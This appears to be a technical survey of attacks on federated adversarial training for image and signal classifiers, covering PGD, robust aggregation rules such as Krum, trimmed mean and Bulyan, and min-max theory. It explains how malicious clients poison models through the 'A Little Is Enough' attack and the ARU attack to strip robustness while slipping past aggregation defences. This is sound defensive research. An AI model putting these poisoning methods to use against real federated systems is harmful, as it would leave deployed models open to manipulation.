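# Attacks on federated adversarial training and their effect on the global model

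## Background on federated learning and adversarial training

Federated learning is a way to train one shared machine-learning model, the global model, on data that stays with clients such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting parameters to a central server, which combines them into the global model. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) lists next-word prediction on Google's keyboard, voice recognition in Apple's Siri and credit analysis across financial institutions as applications of federated learning.

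An image classifier that does very well on ordinary pictures will often fail on one that someone has slightly and deliberately altered, even if a person can't see the change. Adversarial training addresses this by training the model on such pictures with their correct labels. Federated adversarial training (FAT) combines this method with federated learning. Clients alter inputs from their own data and train on them, and the global model should then resist manipulation without anyone having pooled any data. This assumes that clients are honest, but a malicious client can also target the robustness itself.

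### A round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server sends the current parameters $\theta^t$ to the clients it has selected for that round, the quorum. Client $k$ starts from $\theta^t$, trains for a while on its own data, and returns its own version, $\theta_k^t$. The server then averages what it receives. In FedAvg, the scheme that McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017 and still the most common one, each client's weight in the average is its share of the data:

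$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{D_k}{D}\,\theta_k^t$$

Here $D_k$ is the number of samples that client $k$ holds and $D$ is the total for the quorum. A client with 600 of 1,000 samples has three times the weight of a client with 200. Because the server has no access to the data, it accepts the parameters largely without verification.

Averaging works best when every client's data is a random draw from the same distribution, or IID (independent and identically distributed). Real clients' data rarely is. One hospital sees mostly elderly patients, and one phone holds mostly pictures of a dog. Researchers imitate such non-IID data by splitting a standard dataset unevenly among clients. *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this in two ways. In sharding, each client gets samples from only a fixed number of classes. The other method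 draws each client's share of each class from a Dirichlet distribution, and a smaller Dirichlet parameter makes the split more uneven. The paper uses 0.5, at which some clients may have no examples of some classes.

When data differ across clients, each client's training moves the parameters towards values that fit its own data, and the averaged parameters may not fit any client's data very well. This is usually called client drift, and a common measure of it is the distance between a client's parameters and the averaged ones. FedProx, a variant of FedAvg, keeps clients closer together by adding a penalty to each client's loss that grows with the squared distance from the global model.

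### Adversarial examples and how to make them

An adversarial example is an input $x'$ that is close to a real input $x$ but gets a different, wrong label from the model. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the maximum distance allowed between the two inputs. Most experiments in this literature measure that distance in the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. For a colour photograph, a budget of 8/255 means that no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

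The simplest way to find such an input is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training a network means computing how its loss changes with the parameters. FGSM computes instead how the loss changes with the input, and then moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction makes the loss larger. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same in many small steps:

$$x^{(s+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\!\left(x^{(s)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta; x^{(s)}, y)\right)$$

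$L$ is the loss, $y$ the correct label and $\eta$ the step size. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves the image back to the nearest permitted point if a step has carried it outside the budget. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) explains that PGD also begins from a random point within the budget rather than from the image itself. "PGD-20" means twenty steps. Because PGD can adjust its direction at each step, it usually finds stronger examples than FGSM.

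Every participant in federated learning receives the model's parameters, which are what an attacker needs to run projected gradient descent (PGD). In the threat model of Xiong and colleagues, a single current or former client can craft adversarial examples against its own local model and then use them on other clients, whose models tend to fail on the same inputs. Ordinary federated training gave no protection in a test by Zhang and colleagues, who trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD. The federated model classified 85.81% of unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The centrally trained model also scored zero under attack.

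A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A model is robust on an input only if no perturbation within the budget changes the label, but projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the gradient and doesn't check every perturbation. If the gradients are useless for this search, a condition known as gradient masking, PGD finds few of the adversarial examples that exist, and the measured robust accuracy is too high. Apparent robust accuracy is robust accuracy under a standard test that someone may have manipulated the model to pass.

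### The min-max objective

Adversarial training turns PGD from a test into a source of training data. Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2017, as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta; x', y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation, which PGD solves approximately, searches for the permitted version of each training input with the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on that version. Training alternates between the two steps and generates new adversarial examples each time, because the old ones were computed for earlier parameters.

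Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. With ten PGD steps, a client makes ten extra passes through the network for each batch before each training step. The model also has to be large to do well on both clean and attacked inputs, which is a problem for phones and other devices with little memory. *FedProphet* (MLSys 2025) addresses this problem. Researchers still use adversarial training because the alternatives have done badly. Xiong and colleagues call it the only effective defence against adversarial examples to date, and describe FAT as the state of the art for federated learning. The first claim is a bit strong, since there are also methods that prove robustness mathematically. Xiong and colleagues also note that adversarial training works only against the kinds of attack included in the training examples.

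### What FAT achieves when every client is honest

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, were by their own account the first to combine the two methods. In their protocol each client takes a minibatch of $N$ samples, turns the first $K$ of them into adversarial examples with PGD, leaves the rest alone, and computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta; x_{\mathrm{adv}}^{(i)}, y^{(i)}\big) + \sum_{i=K+1}^{N}\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta; x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}\big)$$

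The ratio $K/N$ sets the fraction of each training batch that is adversarial. At a ratio of 0.5 and a batch size of 64, the client trains on 32 adversarial images and 32 ordinary ones. The server aggregates the results as in any other federated system and needs no information about the adversarial training.

The first experiments used an idealised setting in which 51 clients held equal shares of the data, all took part in every round, and $K/N$ was 0.5. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

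| Dataset | Budget ($L_\infty$) | PGD steps | Central training: clean / robust (%) | FAT: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 99.15 / 92.76 | 99.09 / 90.92 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 15 | 89.33 / 80.35 | 88.67 / 69.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 | 75.20 / 38.58 | 70.29 / 35.59 |

Clean accuracy barely falls on the two easier datasets. Robust accuracy falls by two or three points on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and by eleven points on Fashion-MNIST.

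Federated adversarial training was less stable on FE-MNIST, a more realistic test. This dataset contains handwritten characters in 62 classes, divided among 3,500 users, so the data is non-IID from the start. Zizzo and colleagues selected three clients per round for 2,500 rounds. When they kept $K/N$ at 0.5 or 1.0, training never converged. It did work with a ratio of 0.1 for the first 200 rounds and 0.8 for the remaining 2,300, reaching 33.69% robust accuracy and 72.28% clean accuracy. Switching to 0.5 instead of 0.8 gave 27.68% robust and 74.81% clean accuracy. FedAvg without adversarial training reached 82.61% clean accuracy, about ten points higher than the 0.8 schedule, but 0% robust accuracy. Central adversarial training reached 37.21% robust and 82.11% clean accuracy, but it used a different optimiser, so the results are not fully comparable.

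When Zizzo and colleagues repeated the test in that experiment with 100 PGD steps and 40 random restarts, robust accuracy on all their FE-MNIST models dropped by a further 10 to 20%, and they could not explain why. The standard test was too easy, so it overstated the robustness even of these models, which nobody had tampered with.

These are the results of 2020, and they are history now. Later work has mostly gone after the non-IID problem, which turned out to be worse than the early numbers suggest. Zhang and colleagues, with 100 clients of whom 10 took part in each round, got 58.75% clean and 26.11% robust accuracy (PGD-20) from plain FAT on CIFAR-10 with IID data. With non-IID data the figures were 15.27% and 13.00%, not far above guessing among ten classes. Dang and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse when each client held only two classes: clean accuracy fell from 66.23% to 26.67%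 and robust accuracy from 51.51% to 24.54%. They brought it back to 70.09% and 54.79% by sharing 40% of the data among the clients, which rather defeats the purpose of keeping the data at home. (Their headline result for central training is against FGSM, a weaker test than PGD, so it would be unwise to set their percentages beside the others.)

*Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why adversarial training makes non-IID data so much more harmful. Each client generates adversarial examples with its own local model, which is already biased towards its own data. The examples carry that bias, and training on them increases it. Zhu, Yao and colleagues found that client drift increased with the strength of the adversarial examples, and that the robust accuracy of plain federated adversarial training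 fell in the later stages of training, while that of central training did not.

Their remedy, Slack Federated Adversarial Training (SFAT), changes only the weights in the average. Each client reports its loss on adversarial examples along with its parameters, and the server gives more weight to the clients with the lowest losses, by a factor of 1.2 in one of their settings. On non-IID CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 58.13% to 63.36% and robust accuracy from 32.56% to 37.14% under PGD-20 and from 29.17% to 31.66% under AutoAttack, a stronger battery of attacks. Favouring the clients with high losses instead made results worse, which supports the explanation. The gain is modest, though, at 1.4 to 3.0 points under PGD-20 in runs with 10 to 50 clients. The method also relies on clients to report their losses truthfully. *Slack Federated Adversarial Training* (Zhu, Han and colleagues,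 2025) later extended it to federations where some clients do adversarial training and others do only ordinary training.

*Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 among these studies, but it uses a different sort of system. Its clients start from a large vision model pretrained on ImageNet, train and share only a small set of added parameters, and each keep their own final classification layer. With 15 clients, it reports 60.83% clean accuracy and 57.52% under PGD. Three things count against reading this as an improvement from 37% to 57%. First, the figures are averages over personalised models, each tested on data like its own client's, rather than the score of one global model. Second, the data was only mildly non-IID, with a Dirichlet parameter of 10 where Zhang and colleagues used 0.5. Third, the baseline looks odd, because FedAvg with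 PGD training scores 39.25% on clean images and 42.50% on attacked ones, and the same inversion appears on all four datasets. The attack budget always allows leaving an image unchanged, so a PGD attack that found the worst case could never raise accuracy. The attack in these tests evidently missed some of the worst cases, so the robust figures are probably too high.

### Robust aggregation

If the server takes a plain average of client updates, one malicious client can move the global model anywhere by sending a sufficiently extreme update. Much of the literature calls such clients Byzantine, after a classic problem about treacherous generals. Rules that limit their influence are called robust aggregation rules, and four of them recur. Below, $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of malicious clients the server prepares for.

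For each model parameter, the coordinate-wise median sorts the values that the clients sent and keeps the middle one.

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter, but it drops the outlying values and averages the rest. Qi and colleagues describe the common version, which removes a fraction of the values from the top and the bottom. Zizzo and colleagues used another, which keeps the $n-2f$ values closest to the median.

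Krum scores each whole update by summing its squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest other updates, then adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. It relies on the assumption that honest updates cluster together. However, one large change to a single parameter can produce the same squared distance as many small changes spread over thousands of parameters.

Bulyan combines two aggregation rules. It applies Krum repeatedly until it has $n-2f$ candidates, and then takes their trimmed mean.

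Suppose five clients send values for one parameter. Four are honest and send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, while the fifth is malicious and sends 9. The honest average is 1.025, but the plain average of all five is 2.62. The median is 1.1. A trimmed mean with $f=1$ drops the malicious 9 and the honest 0.7, then averages the other three to get about 1.13. Both versions of the rule give this result here. If the malicious client had sent 1.2 instead, its value would have survived the trimming, because these rules remove values that are far from the rest, regardless of who sent them.

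In the experiments of Zizzo and colleagues, which used 51 clients, Krum and the trimmed mean were designed to tolerate up to 24 malicious clients, and Bulyan up to 12. The experiments did not include the coordinate-wise median, which can tolerate up to 25. The median of 51 values is the 26th in order, so if 25 malicious clients all send enormous values, the median is still the largest honest value. As long as most clients are honest, the median stays within the range of the honest values, though an attacker can push it to the edge of that range.

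Aggregation rules that tolerate malicious clients discard information from honest clients even when nobody attacks, which can reduce accuracy. A trimmed mean that prepares for 24 malicious clients out of 51 keeps three values per parameter, and Krum keeps one of the 51 updates. On MNIST with no malicious clients, Krum lowered FAT's robust accuracy from 90.92% to 81.82%, while the trimmed mean and Bulyan did not lower it. On Fashion-MNIST, none of the three reduced it noticeably. These are the best values each run reached, not the final ones. Non-IID data adds a further difficulty because honest clients with unusual data also send unusual updates. Qi and colleagues put one client with deliberately wrong labels among 15 with differing data and plotted the updates in three dimensions. The malicious client's update overlapped with those of some honest clients.

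Robust aggregation protects the global model from bad clients. It differs from secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that keeps each client's update private by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. The two are hard to combine because Krum needs the distances between individual updates and the median needs their individual values, and the server can't recover either from the sum. Zizzo and colleagues use "secure aggregation" to mean robust aggregation, applying the term to Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan.

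## How attacking robustness differs from ordinary poisoning

Researchers developed robust aggregation to stop ordinary poisoning, which takes two main forms. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which lower the model's accuracy in general, from backdoor attacks, which change its behaviour on only a few inputs. In the paper's backdoor example, a malicious client adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The finished model then classifies any green car with that mark as a bird.

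An attack on federated adversarial training (FAT) makes the model fail on almost any input, as untargeted poisoning does, but only once someone has perturbed that input. On unperturbed inputs, the model works normally, as it does after a backdoor attack.

### The objectives side by side

All of these attackers want to push the global model towards particular parameters $\theta$. They differ in which loss they try to change and whether they need to keep the clean loss (the average loss on unaltered inputs) low.

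| Attack | What the attacker does to the loss | Limit on clean loss | Where the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted poisoning | raises $\mathbb{E}[L(\theta; x, y)]$ | none | ordinary inputs |
| Trigger backdoor | lowers $\mathbb{E}[L(\theta; \tau(x), t)]$ | at most $H$ | inputs with the trigger |
| Attack on FAT | raises $\mathbb{E}[\max_\delta L(\theta; x+\delta, y)]$ | at most $H$ | inputs that someone perturbs |

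Here $\tau(x)$ is the input with the trigger added, $t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and $\delta$ is a perturbation within the budget. $H$ is the highest clean loss that the attacker expects to go unnoticed. Kim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, state the objective of their own attack on FAT, adversarial robustness unhardening (ARU), in a form equivalent to this:

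$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta; x+\delta, y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta; x, y)\right] \le H$$

$S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. The worst-case loss is never lower than the clean loss, so without the limit $H$ the attacker could succeed just by making the clean loss very high, which is untargeted poisoning.

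A careful server will also test the model with projected gradient descent (PGD). *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes an attacker with a harder goal. The attacker wants the model to have high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy under standard PGD, up to the largest budget the server will test, but also a hidden weakness that the attacker can exploit within that budget. This is possible only because PGD can miss adversarial examples, for instance because of gradient masking.

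A trigger backdoor is hard to distinguish from an attack on robustness when the trigger is faint. If the mark changes no pixel by more than $\epsilon$, it is one of the perturbations that adversarial training is supposed to protect against, and Zizzo and colleagues count such a backdoor among the ways to attack FAT. Kim and colleagues consider pixel-pattern triggers strictly weaker than evasion attacks, which alter inputs to a finished model. An attacker using a trigger can't switch to a different wrong label at will, and a backdoor that has only partly taken hold works less often. That's mostly fair, but triggers have one practical advantage. Anyone can put the same mark on any input, whereas PGD requires the model's parameters and a new computation for each image.

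### Consequences for detection and repair

A server that checks only clean accuracy will miss the loss of robustness, and may even record an improvement. On FE-MNIST, Zizzo and colleagues got about ten points more clean accuracy without adversarial training than with it, so malicious clients who replaced the robust model with the ordinary one would have raised clean accuracy. To detect the loss, the server has to run its own attacks on the model. This requires labelled data that federated learning doesn't supply, and the measured robustness depends on which attack the server runs.

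The attacker's aim is also directly opposed to that of the honest clients, who choose $\theta$ to minimise the expected worst-case loss, while the attacker chooses $\theta$ to maximise it. A trigger backdoor usually involves no such conflict. Honest clients have no pictures with the trigger, so their training has little effect on how the model handles such pictures, and a malicious client can train one model to do well on both the main task and the backdoor. Kim and colleagues describe a backdoor objective as often orthogonal to the global one, while in ARU the two "directly oppose each other" and a client can't optimise both at once.

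Attacking robustness is harder when the other clients are training a robust model, because a malicious client must still obtain a non-robust one. If honest clients continue training after the attack, their updates should also make the model more robust again, though only experiments can show how fast. Their training would probably counteract the attack less if PGD couldn't find the weakness it introduced, because honest clients use PGD to make their training examples.

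An attack on FAT does harm only when someone later attacks the finished model. Untargeted poisoning gives users wrong answers on ordinary inputs, and they may complain, but after an attack on FAT they may never notice anything. If nobody ever perturbs an input, they could even be better off. The person who exploits the weakness need not be the one who corrupted the training, since any client can run PGD on its copy of the global model. Kim and colleagues call this coordination between a train-time and a test-time adversary, and believed they were the first to analyse it.

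Avent and colleagues had already written that an adversary could corrupt training to make a model easier to attack later. A targeted attack might leave the model open to particular types of adversarial example, and an untargeted one might "degrade the effectiveness of adversarial training". They warned that detecting backdoors may not be enough if the finished model has to be robust. They suggested combining adversarial training with a training-time defence such as robust aggregation or differential privacy, which adds random noise to reduce the influence of any one contribution. They reported no experiments on this and called the area speculative and unexplored.

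In 2020, Zizzo and colleagues pointed out that aggregation rules that trim heavily may themselves damage robustness. It was therefore an open question whether a federated system could defend against both malicious clients and adversarial examples at the same time.

### Small changes to many weights

Robust aggregation rules compare parameters, but a model can have nearly the same parameters as a robust one without being robust. A linear classifier shows why, because its worst case has an exact formula.

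The classifier computes a score $w\cdot x + b$ from the input features $x$, and predicts class $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. With $y$ as the correct class, the margin $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive whenever the prediction is right. Someone who may change each feature by up to $\epsilon$ does the most damage by moving every feature the full distance against the correct class, so that $\delta_i = -\epsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Each feature then takes $\epsilon|w_i|$ off the margin, which leaves

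$$y(w\cdot x+b) - \epsilon\|w\|_1$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Suppose 10,000 of the weights are zero, and a malicious update adds 0.001 to each. The $L_2$ norm of this change, the straight-line distance, is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.001^2} = 0.1$. The sum of absolute weights rises by 10, so at $\epsilon = 0.03$ the worst-case margin falls by up to 0.3. If the update instead adds 0.1 to a single zero weight, the $L_2$ norm of the change is the same, but the worst-case margin falls by only 0.003. An input with a worst-case margin of 0.2 would still be safe after the change to one weight, with a margin of 0.197. After the change to 10,000 weights, its margin could fall to −0.1, which means that an adversarial example exists.

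If the 10,000 features are zero in ordinary data, the update changes neither the clean margin nor the measured clean accuracy. (The full 0.3 applies when the features can move in either direction from zero.) With other data, the same update could ruin clean accuracy as well. For example, if those features averaged 0.5, the score on ordinary inputs would shift by 5. A small $L_2$ distance therefore protects neither clean nor robust accuracy, but the server can easily see a fall in clean accuracy.

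Krum would treat both updates alike if they were equally far from the honest ones in $L_2$ distance. The coordinate-wise median is computed for each weight separately, but it can also let through a shift of 0.001 if honest clients' values for that weight vary by more than this. The example illustrates the problem but doesn't establish it for deep networks, where a weight affects the output through many layers and no formula this simple gives the worst-case margin.

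### Theory of min-max learning with malicious participants

Adversarial training is a min-max problem, and there is a little theory on solving such problems when some participants are malicious. Adibi, Mitra and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first formal guarantees for this in *Distributed Statistical Min-Max Learning in the Presence of Byzantine Agents*. They consider a function $f(\theta, v)$, where one side chooses $\theta$ to minimize it and the other chooses $v$ to maximize it. The goal is a saddle point, where neither side can do better by changing its own variable alone. A fraction $\alpha$ of the $M$ agents are malicious, know everything about the system and can collude.

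Simply stepping downhill in $\theta$ and uphill in $v$ can diverge even when every agent is honest. Adibi and colleagues therefore use the extragradient method, which takes two steps per round. The agents first send gradients at the current point, and the server combines them with a trimmed mean and takes a trial step. The agents then send gradients at the trial point, which the server uses to take the real step from the original point. The trimmed mean sets an upper and a lower limit from half of the agents' values, clips the other half to those limits, and averages that half.

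The main theorem assumes that $f$ is smooth, convex in $\theta$ and concave in $v$, and that both variables stay within bounded convex sets. Honest agents must draw their data from the same distribution, and their gradients must be right on average, with bounded variance. Fewer than 1/16 of the agents may be malicious, and there must be at least $48\log(16dT^2)$ agents, where $d$ is the dimension of the larger variable and $T$ is the number of rounds. Under these conditions Adibi and colleagues prove the following limit, which fails with a probability of at most $1/T$:

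$$\phi_T \le \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\sigma D}{\sqrt{M}} + \sigma D\sqrt{\alpha}\right) + \frac{D^2}{\eta T}$$

$\phi_T$ measures how far the averaged result is from a saddle point, and is zero only at a saddle point. $D$ is the size of the sets, $\eta$ is the step size, $\sigma$ is the noise in the gradients, and $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. More rounds shrink the last term but not the others. Adding agents reduces the part with $\sqrt{M}$. The $\sqrt{\alpha}$ part remains if the share of malicious agents stays the same, and doubles if that share quadruples.

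The condition on the number of agents is stricter than it looks. For 100 parameters and 1,024 rounds, an example Adibi and colleagues use, it requires about 1,020 agents, twenty times the number of clients in the 2020 experiments on FAT with robust aggregation. The theorem's accompanying simulations use a small game with ten variables on each side, not a neural network.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) removes several of these restrictions. Its results allow any malicious minority, and some allow honest clients' data to differ by a bounded amount $\zeta$. Instead of convexity and concavity, it requires the update direction always to point broadly towards a single solution, with a strength $\mu$. Even with noise-free gradients, the method only gets to within a distance of order $\sqrt{c\alpha}\,\zeta/\mu$ of that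 solution, where $c$ depends on the aggregation rule. This matches a known lower bound, so with non-IID data, malicious clients can cause an error that further training cannot remove.

This theory also measures error in the $L_2$ norm. Tupitsa and colleagues call an aggregation rule robust if the expected squared $L_2$ distance between its output and the average of the honest updates is at most $c\alpha\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ is a limit on the expected squared distance between any two honest updates. This definition does not limit how the error is spread across the weights. In the linear example, an error of fixed $L_2$ size can reduce the margin a hundred times more when it is spread over 10,000 weights than when it is confined to one.

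They also propose a method that can reach any desired accuracy. Randomly chosen clients recompute one another's gradients, and the server removes both clients whenever their results differ. This works only if all clients have the same data distribution and a checker can reproduce the sample the other client used, which is normally private in federated learning.

Tupitsa and colleagues trained a neural network on MNIST with 20 clients, 4 of them malicious. Their adversary chooses one noise pattern to add to every image, with a penalty on its size, whereas federated adversarial training finds a separate perturbation for each image within a fixed budget. They report validation error but not robust accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the malicious clients made the model less robust.

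Theory on ordinary minimisation is more developed and doesn't need convexity. In one respect it fits FAT better, because each client solves the inner maximisation on its own device and the server only receives updates meant to reduce a loss. For non-convex problems, *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) bounds the average squared size of the gradient, again with a remainder that grows with the malicious share and with the differences between clients' data. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, prove matching lower bounds, so errors of this sort are unavoidable in general. But a small gradient only means that training has nearly stopped changing the model, which may still not be robust. These theorems also usually assume that honest clients' gradients are correct on average, which may not hold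 because PGD only approximates the inner maximum.

None of these bounds guarantees a deep network's robust accuracy. Such a network's loss is not convex in its weights or concave in its input, and training has no single solution to approach. The bounds also apply to losses, distances and gradients, while robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs classified correctly, and the hidden constants make it impossible to convert one into the other. Even with zero error, the bounds would guarantee only the result of honest training, and the honestly trained FAT model of 2020 still misclassified most attacked CIFAR-10 images.

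## Simulations with ordinary poisoning attacks

In 2020, Zizzo and colleagues tested federated adversarial training (FAT) against an attack that other researchers had designed for ordinary training. The attackers did not specifically target robustness or try to keep clean accuracy high, but they still halved the robust accuracy on one of the two datasets.

### The "A Little Is Enough" attack

Honest clients never send exactly the same parameters, because they train on different data. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed how malicious clients can hide within this natural spread. They treat the honest values of each parameter as draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. All the malicious clients then send the same value:

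$$\mu + k\sigma$$

The attackers first train honestly on their own data and estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each parameter from the results, so they don't need to see any honest client's update. They use the same $k$ for every parameter. If $k$ is small enough, some honest values lie further from the mean than the malicious one, and a rule that removes outliers will remove those honest values first. The attack shifts every parameter slightly in every round.

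The attack works best with the largest $k$ that still lets the attackers control the median. With 24 malicious clients out of 50, they need two honest clients whose values are further out than theirs. Baruch and colleagues set $k = 1.75$, the value that 2/50 of a normal distribution exceeds. This is a little optimistic, because only the 26 honest values vary at random, and on average one of them lies beyond $1.75\sigma$. Using 2/26 gives a $k$ of about 1.43.

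The trimmed mean in the FAT experiments kept only the three values closest to the median. If the median is malicious, all three are identical malicious values, and the global model gets exactly the parameter that the attackers chose. Bulyan, configured for 12 malicious clients, also keeps three values per parameter, from the 27 updates that Krum selects. Identical malicious updates are at zero distance from one another, so Krum may select all 12.

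Attackers can move the model further when honest clients differ more. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* requires high variance between clients' gradients, according to the paper's published abstract. Non-IID data increases that variance. Adversarial training may increase it too, since Zhu, Yao and colleagues found that client drift grows with the strength of the adversarial examples. If so, attackers could move the model further in FAT than in ordinary training, but the 2020 experiments did not compare the two.

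### Results on FAT

Zizzo and colleagues used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 51 clients that sent an update after every batch of 64 images. Each aggregation rule faced its maximum number of malicious clients, 24 for the trimmed mean and 12 for Bulyan. The attackers set $k$ to −1.5 against the trimmed mean and −1 against Bulyan. (The minus sign means that they moved every parameter down instead of up.)

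In each pair of figures in the table below, the first is from a run without malicious clients and the second is from a run under attack. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is roughly the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under projected gradient descent (PGD).

| Dataset | Rule | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Robust / clean (%) |
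|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 99.03 → 93.98 | 92.82 → 46.20 | 94 → 49 |
| MNIST | Bulyan | 99.06 → 96.57 | 92.71 → 79.01 | 94 → 82 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 85.07 → 70.02 | 69.07 → 50.54 | 81 → 72 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Bulyan | 88.94 → 78.09 | 69.97 → 60.09 | 79 → 77 |

On MNIST, robust accuracy clearly fell more than clean accuracy. Under the trimmed mean, clean accuracy fell by 5 points and robust accuracy by 47. A clean accuracy of 94% is low enough for MNIST to make an experienced engineer suspicious, but on a new task the server's operator wouldn't know what accuracy to expect.

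On Fashion-MNIST, clean and robust accuracy fell together. The trimmed mean lost 15 points of clean accuracy and 18.5 of robust accuracy, while Bulyan lost slightly more clean accuracy than robust accuracy. Of the images that the Bulyan model still classified correctly, 77% were also classified correctly under PGD, compared with 79% before the poisoning. Robust accuracy fell mostly because the poisoning made the model worse at classifying images in general.

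Only the MNIST results therefore support the idea that robustness fails before clean accuracy. One possible reason for the difference is that handwritten digits are easy to classify, so a model's parameters can contain a lot of error before it misreads unaltered digits. Baruch and colleagues found a similar difference between easy and hard tasks in ordinary training. When they shifted every client's parameters by $1.5\sigma$ with no defence, the best accuracy fell from 96.1% to 77.8% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 17.5% on CIFAR-10. If this explanation is right, the attack would be easier to notice on harder and more realistic tasks. Zizzo and colleagues didn't run it on CIFAR-10 because of the computation required.

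The scores also make the attacked models look more robust than they are, because each comes from the round with the highest robust accuracy. Under the trimmed mean on MNIST, robust accuracy dropped quickly after reaching 46.20%. A real server couldn't stop training at the best round unless it measured robust accuracy itself.

### Trimmed mean or Bulyan

Zizzo and colleagues concluded that only Bulyan "offered meaningful defensive performance". But Bulyan was tested against half as many malicious clients as the trimmed mean was, and those clients shifted each parameter by a third less.

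The different values of $k$ are defensible because each is close to the largest $k$ that controls the median. When only honest clients are counted, this limit is about 1.45 for the trimmed mean with 24 malicious clients out of 51, and about 1.1 for Bulyan's second stage with 12 malicious updates among 27. The different numbers of attackers are harder to defend if the purpose is to choose a rule. A server that expects 12 malicious clients can also configure the trimmed mean for 12, and would then average 27 values per parameter, at least 15 of them honest. With Bulyan, it would average three values, all of which could be malicious.

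Baruch and colleagues had already compared the rules against equal numbers of attackers, in ordinary training, and the trimmed mean did better. On MNIST, with 12 malicious clients out of 51 and a shift of $1.5\sigma$, Bulyan lost more accuracy than the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients malicious and a shift of $1\sigma$, accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under the trimmed mean. (These are relative falls, since the accuracy without an attack was only 59.6%.)

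Plain averaging did best, with a fall of 28%, because the honest majority dilutes a small shift. The 2020 study did not test plain averaging against this attack. In its trimmed-mean test, 24 of 51 clients shifted their parameters by $1.5\sigma$. This would have moved a plain average by about $0.7\sigma$, while the trimmed mean could pass on the whole $1.5\sigma$. Plain averaging does not defend against extreme updates, but without this comparison it is unclear whether the robust rules reduced or increased the damage to FAT.

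### Label flipping and random noise

Kim and colleagues compared adversarial robustness unhardening (ARU), their own attack on FAT, with two older attacks. In label flipping, malicious clients train on data with wrong labels. In the random noise attack, they send random updates. Both can lower robust accuracy by making the whole model worse. The researchers ran the comparison on CIFAR-10, with and without a trimmed mean, and reported the results as curves over the rounds of the attack. With the trimmed mean, label flipping and random noise reduced robustness less than ARU did.

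Kim and colleagues attribute this to the limit on clean loss in ARU's objective. A model that still does well on ordinary images has parameters close to those that honest clients send, so the trimmed mean removes less of the malicious update. Label flipping and random noise have no such limit, and their updates are further from the average.

This is plausible for these two attacks, but it doesn't hold for poisoning in general. "A Little Is Enough" has no limit on clean loss either, yet it stays close to the average by construction. Kim and colleagues cite that attack but did not include it in the comparison. Their result therefore shows that ARU does better than two crude attacks that aren't designed to get past a trimmed mean, but not whether it does better than an ordinary attack that is. The 2020 figures don't show this either, since they come from other datasets, a different perturbation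 budget and a much larger share of malicious clients.

### Adversarial examples as poison

A malicious client can also use adversarial examples as training data. *How Potent are Evasion Attacks for Poisoning Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers?* (Wang, Sahay and Brinton, 2023) tested this on models that identify a radio signal's modulation type. Three of the ten devices were malicious from round 25 onward. In each of those rounds, they perturbed their own signals using a one-step gradient method on the current global model, kept the correct labels, and trained on the result. The server combined the devices' updates with a plain weighted average.

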